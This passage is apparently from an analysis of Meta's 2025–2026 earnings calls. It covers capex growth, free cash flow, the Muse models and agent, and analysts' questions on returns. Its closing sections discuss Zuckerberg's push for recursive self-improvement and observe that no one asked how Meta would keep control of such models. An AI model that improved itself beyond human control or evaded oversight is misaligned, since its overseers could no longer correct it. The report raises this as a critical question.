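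In the Bloomberg article, Stefan Slowinski of BNP Paribas thought Meta could earn back hundreds of billions of dollars of capex only through more advertising, which it would probably manage, but slowly. The spending reminded others of the metaverse. Jason Helfstein of Oppenheimer downgraded the shares because Meta was again investing heavily without knowing how much revenue would follow. Saifutdinova reports in *Meta shares collapsed by 14%* that Benchmark also withdrew its buy recommendation. Bloomberg put Meta's return on invested capital at 25%, down from a record of nearly 32% the quarter before. The tax charge may explain part of that drop, depending on how Bloomberg calculated the return.

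Morningstar's Khan was "not as pessimistic" and kept a fair value estimate of $850 a share, when the shares were trading at about $683 after hours. Khan argued that AI was already making Meta's advertising more effective, which helped raise ad prices by 10%, and that Meta needed its own models because running another company's at its scale would cost too much. The first point has good support in Meta's results. The second is a reason not to pay OpenAI or Google for every answer Meta's assistant gives, but Meta could also run other developers' open-weight models on its own servers without paying for each use. Meta's need for its own models also doesn't determine how far ahead of demand it should build.

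### The January 2026 call

Three months later, in January 2026, Meta forecast capex of $115–135 billion for the year, above the $110.7 billion analysts had expected, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The midpoint was 73% more than Meta's 2025 capex.

Zuckerberg said little about what the money would earn. Nowak asked about the largest opportunities for revenue and return on capital over the next three, five and ten years. Zuckerberg warned that his answers on this call might be "somewhat unfulfilling", because Meta was only six months into rebuilding its AI work and had yet to release the results. He mentioned subscriptions, advertising in the Meta AI assistant, and shopping. When Anmuth asked about MSL's progress towards a frontier model, Zuckerberg said early signs were positive but gave no specifics. He expected the first models, due in the coming months, to be good but to matter more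 as a sign of how quickly Meta was improving.

Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked whether Meta needed a leading general-purpose model. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had to control the technology to build the products it wanted, and that companies would not always offer frontier AI to everyone through an API, partly for competitive reasons and partly for safety. He had given much the same reasons in July for not publishing all of Meta's own models. Zuckerberg's answer is a stronger reason for Meta to have its own models than Khan's argument about cost.

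Li said that Meta expected its operating income to be higher in 2026 than in 2025. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein took this to mean that profit would grow faster than in 2025, but Li corrected him, saying she meant only that the dollar amount would be higher. On the follow-up call, Youssef Squali of Truist Securities calculated that with 20% revenue growth and unchanged operating income, the operating margin would fall from 41% to the mid-30s. Li answered that Meta didn't run its business to hit a target margin.

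### Why investors accepted the larger plan

Osipov's *Meta gave a strong revenue outlook. Shares jumped 10%* linked the shares' 10% rise in evening trading to the revenue forecast. Meta expected first-quarter revenue of $53.5–56.5 billion, with a midpoint 7% above analysts' estimate of $51.4 billion. Nowak said that this would be Meta's fastest growth in almost five years.

The three calls are easier to compare with the forecasts converted into growth over the same quarter a year earlier:

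| Call | Revenue growth, latest quarter | Revenue growth forecast for next quarter | Expense growth expected in 2026 | Shares after hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 22% | 17–24% | above 2025's 20–24% | up about 11% |
| October 2025 | 26% | 16–22% | well above 2025's 22–24% | down 8% |
| January 2026 | 24% | 26–34% | 38–44% | up 10% |

In October, Meta forecast slower revenue growth and faster expense growth, so investors could expect pressure on profits but had no figure for how severe it might be. In January, expected expense growth was much higher, but revenue growth was also speeding up.

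Meta's profit promise helped because, if kept, it ruled out a fall in operating income. But the promise was modest, and Meta's expense forecast was higher than expected. The midpoint of its range was $165.5 billion, while analysts had expected about $150 billion for the year, according to *Meta Stock Finds Its Footing as Growth Math Starts Beating CapEx Concerns*. Revenue would have to beat analysts' forecasts by more than $15 billion just to leave their profit estimates unchanged. The promise was most useful as a clue to revenue, since Meta could keep it only if sales grew by roughly $50 billion.

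The revenue outlook probably mattered more. In July the shares had risen by about as much without any profit promise, and Li had warned on that call that heavy investment would affect profit growth in some years. Investors had also had three months to get used to the idea of capex above $100 billion, so January's figure was less of a shock.

Their approval depended on an advertising business that was unlikely to keep growing so fast. Li said full-year growth would be lower than growth in the first quarter, when a weaker dollar would add about four percentage points. Zuckerberg said advertising would be by far the most important source of growth for the next couple of years, so new AI products were unlikely to make up for a slowdown.

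Anmuth also asked whether free cash flow would stay positive in 2026. Li said Meta was in a strong position to support its investments with the cash it generated, but didn't answer yes or no. The profit promise did not cover cash flow. Meta's operations would have to bring in about $9 billion more cash than in 2025 to pay for capex at the midpoint of the range, and about $19 billion more at the top.

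## April to October 2026: the Muse models, new revenue plans and negative free cash flow

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Unlike Llama, it wasn't available to download, but people could use it through the Meta AI assistant. On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 April, Zuckerberg said the release showed that the lab was on track. Li reported double-digit percentage growth in Meta AI sessions per user. Revenue had grown by 33% and the operating margin was 41%, but the shares fell.

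### Higher prices and larger commitments

Meta had raised its 2026 capex forecast by $10 billion, to $125–145 billion. In its results release, Meta (2026) attributed the increase to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data centres for future years. Zuckerberg singled out memory prices. Most of the extra money would therefore buy no extra computing power. This is worse for shareholders than an ordinary increase, because a server that costs more but does the same work earns a lower return. Meta also forecast that revenue growth would slow to 22–28% in the next quarter. Investors had reacted badly to a similar combination in October 2025.

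Li said that Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in the quarter through multi-year cloud deals and infrastructure purchases. This was more than ten times the increase in the capex forecast.

Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked about 2027, since other companies had spoken of a significant step-up that evening. Li gave no forecast, but said Meta had "continued to underestimate our compute needs", a remark Fortune (2026) also highlighted. She said teams kept finding new projects and Meta's own employees now needed compute for the AI agents they worked with. The remark is believable, but it is weak evidence of good returns, because teams that can get more compute will usually find a use for it, and Li didn't say what the new uses earned.

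### Self-improvement as a condition of staying in the race

Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether the lab would stick to consumer products or, like other labs, also pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Zuckerberg said it had two main goals, agents and self-improvement, and called the second "table stakes". He argued that today's models can still learn from people but will at some point have to improve themselves. He said labs whose models can't do this will stop producing leading models, and so won't have leading products. He added that people confuse self-improvement with coding, which is only one ingredient.

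In July 2025 Zuckerberg had presented self-improvement as a way past the limits of human teaching, and now he also presented it as essential for any serious competitor. The weakest step in his argument is the last, from models to products. Three months later Li said that Meta's reach would let it offer valuable AI products whether or not its models were at the frontier, though she expected a frontier model to open up new markets. If she is right, Meta could fall behind on self-improvement and still have a good business.

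The practical examples on later calls were about Meta's apps. In July Li said AI agents were launching more changes to the ranking systems. In October Zuckerberg described tests in which Meta's newest model improved the recommendation and advertising systems by itself. These improvements could be worth a lot of money, but they don't show a model improving its successor.

### July: selling models, and perhaps compute

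By its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* on 29 July, Meta was selling outside developers API access to Muse Spark 1.1, which was better at coding and at operating a computer. Meta had also released Muse Image and launched a subscription called Meta One. More than a million businesses a week were using its agents to answer customers or complete sales. Zuckerberg expected to charge for business agents partly based on results, as Meta does with advertising.

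He also said Meta might sell compute directly, and that it was getting "a lot of offers" at a significant premium over what it had paid. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked why Meta would sell capacity while renting it from other companies. Zuckerberg replied that there was nowhere near enough compute to meet demand. He thought Meta should prove that it could sell some capacity today, but that selling all of it for a quick profit would be foolish, because selling "intelligence" (the use of a model) would bring much higher margins than selling the capacity itself.

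The premium is the best evidence yet that Meta didn't overpay for its existing capacity, but it reflects a shortage that may not last.

Li explained how far the spending plans were fixed. For 2026 and 2027, Meta wanted as much capacity as it could get. For 2028 and later, it was securing land and power and laying down data-centre and network foundations, but would decide on chips and other expensive items closer to the time. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked whether the plan to maximise capacity reflected demand or supply. Li said that Meta was short of supply, even for its core business. (On the call itself she said "demand"; Meta corrected the word in the transcript.)

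The division suits the longer life of buildings and power connections. But if demand for AI disappoints in 2027, Meta will already have bought or ordered most of that year's machines, and the flexibility Li described will apply only to later spending.

Meta narrowed its capex range to $130–145 billion. Free cash flow fell to $784 million, and *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) contrasted the fall with Zuckerberg's published essays on superintelligence. Meta was already relying more on outside financing. Its debt had grown from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in three months, and the day before the call it had announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas. Li said that long-lived projects suited long-term financing and that more debt would lower Meta's cost of capital.

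### Two questions about return on capital

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked the first question on both calls, both times about return on invested capital (ROIC). In April he asked what Zuckerberg would watch over the next 12 to 24 months to be sure of a healthy return. Zuckerberg called this "a very technical question". He said he looked first at whether the models were good enough for a great product, then at how the product was growing, and only then at revenue and costs. Meta had no very precise plan for how each product would grow. Zuckerberg invited Li to add financial detail, but the operator moved on to the next analyst.

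In July Nowak asked more narrowly which of the new products would grow first and give investors a "quantifiable" return in 2026 or 2027. Zuckerberg went through the list and said he was optimistic about meaningful growth in all of them.

The April answer was more useful because it gave investors a sequence of events they could check. By July the first step was partly complete, and Meta had several ways to charge customers. But neither answer included a target or a date, and the executive who expected everything to grow didn't say which product should get the scarce compute.

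Investors worry least about Meta's spending on advertising projects, which is also the spending Meta can best account for. Li told Gawrelski in April that Meta funds these projects according to their expected return and can measure the results well. In July she reported that new models had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%.

### Why the first Muse models were closed

Sandler also asked in July about returning to open source. Zuckerberg said that open models were good for the world and that Meta still benefited when outsiders improved its work. He had kept the first Muse models closed because he didn't want to burden the new lab with the extra work of making a model for everyone. Such a model has to be more rounded, he said, while one for Meta's own products can be "more jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others. He said Meta would release some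 open models soon and planned "a combination of open and closed models".

He didn't repeat the commercial and safety reasons he had given a year earlier. The plan to sell access is a better explanation than extra work for why Meta would keep a finished model closed for good, because extra work can explain only a delay.

Gawrelski asked why Meta didn't use other companies' open-weight models. Zuckerberg said that they weren't as good as the frontier models and that Meta couldn't be sure other companies would keep releasing them. He also wanted to tune models for Meta's own uses. Meta was relying on other companies' AI at the time, and Li listed the cost among the main reasons for higher expenses.

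He saw no conflict between open models and Meta's API business, because someone still has to run an open model, and efficient data centres would give Meta an advantage. That is true, but any cloud company can run an open model, so Meta would have to compete on price.

By October Meta had released two open-weight models, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, according to an abridged, machine-aided Chinese translation of the October call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called Meta's first frontier model, was not one of them. He wanted to sell as much usage of Meta's best models as possible, because training is a large fixed cost and each additional sale has a high margin.

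### October: the Muse agent

Meta had launched its personal agent, also called Muse, about six weeks before the call of 21 October. The agent does tasks for users, such as shopping and handling email and calendars. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. About a quarter of them used it on a given day, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*. More than a quarter of weekly users shopped with it, and the average purchase was above $200.

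That is about 2.5 million daily users, compared with 3.64 billion for Meta's apps. This is a good start for a new product, and Zuckerberg said Muse was retaining users more than twice as well as Threads had at the same stage. But the first people to try an agent are likely to be unusually keen on it.

Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to earn more per user than Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). The apps bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user. Most people would use Muse free, merchants would pay a commission on sales, and heavy users and businesses would subscribe. At a hypothetical 5% commission, a user would have to make 30 purchases of $200 each in a year for Meta to earn $300.

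Muse is also expensive to run. Meta plans to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year by using capacity that is idle during quiet hours, serving smaller models and generating answers faster. Zuckerberg thought Muse could be highly profitable within a few years if such gains continued. But he wants billions of people to use it. Going from 10 million users to a billion is a hundredfold increase, so even after a tenfold efficiency gain, Meta would need about ten times as much compute for Muse as it uses now if new users were as active as the first ones.

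Management said the new AI businesses could start adding revenue in 2027. Meta's apps earned $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising in the third quarter, mostly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. That was less than 2% of total revenue.

### Free cash flow turns negative

Meta spent $34.9 billion on capex in the third quarter, and its free cash flow was -$2.1 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, linked the pressure on profit and cash to both AI spending and legal settlements. For cash, the capex matters far more. Adding capex back to free cash flow gives the cash from operations:

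| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Cash from operations, $ billion | Capex, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.3 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Second | 60.8 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Third | 64.6 | 32.8 | 34.9 | -2.1 |

Cash from operations was almost the same each quarter, while capex grew by about 75%. Cash from operations was nearly $3 billion higher than in the third quarter of 2025, so the rise in capex accounts for the whole fall in free cash flow since then.

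The fourth quarter should be much worse. Meta again raised the bottom of its capex forecast for the year, which is now $135–145 billion. It had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49–59 billion for the last three months, 41–70% more than in the third quarter. Meta would need $38–48 billion from operations in the fourth quarter, depending on its capex, to keep full-year free cash flow from turning negative, a possibility Li had left open in January.

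The shares still rose after hours, by 2.9% in Veiga's report and by more than 5% in Gerut's. The midpoint of the fourth-quarter revenue forecast was about 1% above analysts' estimates. The midpoint of Meta's new capex range was $140 billion, and Melissa Otto of S&P Global had written before the results that analysts expected about that much.

### The profit promise and the legal settlement

Meta weakened its promise that operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 by excluding a $9.9 billion legal charge from the comparison. The charge came from an August settlement with 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Third-quarter operating income fell by 37% to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Without the charge, it would have risen by 11%.

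Meta's forecasts show why it needed the exception. It expected fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion, which would bring the year's total to about $255–258 billion, and full-year expenses of $175–179 billion, including the charge. Operating income would then be $76–83 billion, just short of 2025's $83.3 billion even at the top of that range. Without the charge, it would be $86–93 billion.

The exception is reasonable for judging the AI spending, because the settlement had nothing to do with AI. But the January promise had no such condition, and Li had been warning investors about possible losses from these cases. More losses may follow. Hours before the October results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, a ruling Meta plans to appeal.

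### Paying for 2027

Li had declined to forecast 2027 capex in April and again in July, when Nowak mentioned public comments about doubling capacity. In October Meta was still working on its budget and promised more specific guidance on its next call. Otto expected capex across the technology industry to grow from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's capex grew at the same rate from $140 billion, it would exceed $210 billion in 2027.

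Meta has found some savings at Reality Labs, which it expects to lose about $15 billion in 2027, down from $18–19 billion in 2026. The $3–4 billion difference would pay for about a week of capex at the rate Meta forecast for the fourth quarter.

The new non-voting shares give Meta another way to raise money. Shareholders will receive one for each share they own, much as in a two-for-one split, and trading should begin in late January 2027. This won't change anyone's percentage ownership of the company. Meta can later issue more of them to raise capital, pay employees or buy companies, which would leave existing shareholders with a claim to a smaller part of the profits. Meta said it had no specific financing plans.

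### Safety on the calls

Nobody on the April call mentioned AI safety or aligning AI systems with human intentions. The dangers Li listed were legal and regulatory. In July Zuckerberg promised that strong privacy and security would be a fundamental part of Meta's agents, and Li mentioned guardrails that let larger businesses set rules for their own agents. The only AI risk Zuckerberg named was relying on other companies' open-weight models.

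In October, according to Eastmoney, he said that safety depends on a balance of power and that Meta therefore wanted to give superintelligence to everyone. He also said that Muse ran in a secure environment and that Meta would soon offer a version whose contents even Meta couldn't read. Wide distribution guards against a few companies controlling AI, and privacy guards against a company spying on its users. But these measures do little about an agent that makes harmful decisions with someone's money, or a user who directs an agent to harm others. A version that Meta can't read could also make such misuse harder to notice.

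Zuckerberg used these calls to tell investors that Meta's models must learn to improve themselves. In April and July he didn't say how Meta would keep control of models that did, though an earnings call isn't where one would expect a full account of safety work. No analyst asked him about control. Sandler came closest when he asked about recursive self-improvement, but he wanted to know whether Meta would compete in it.
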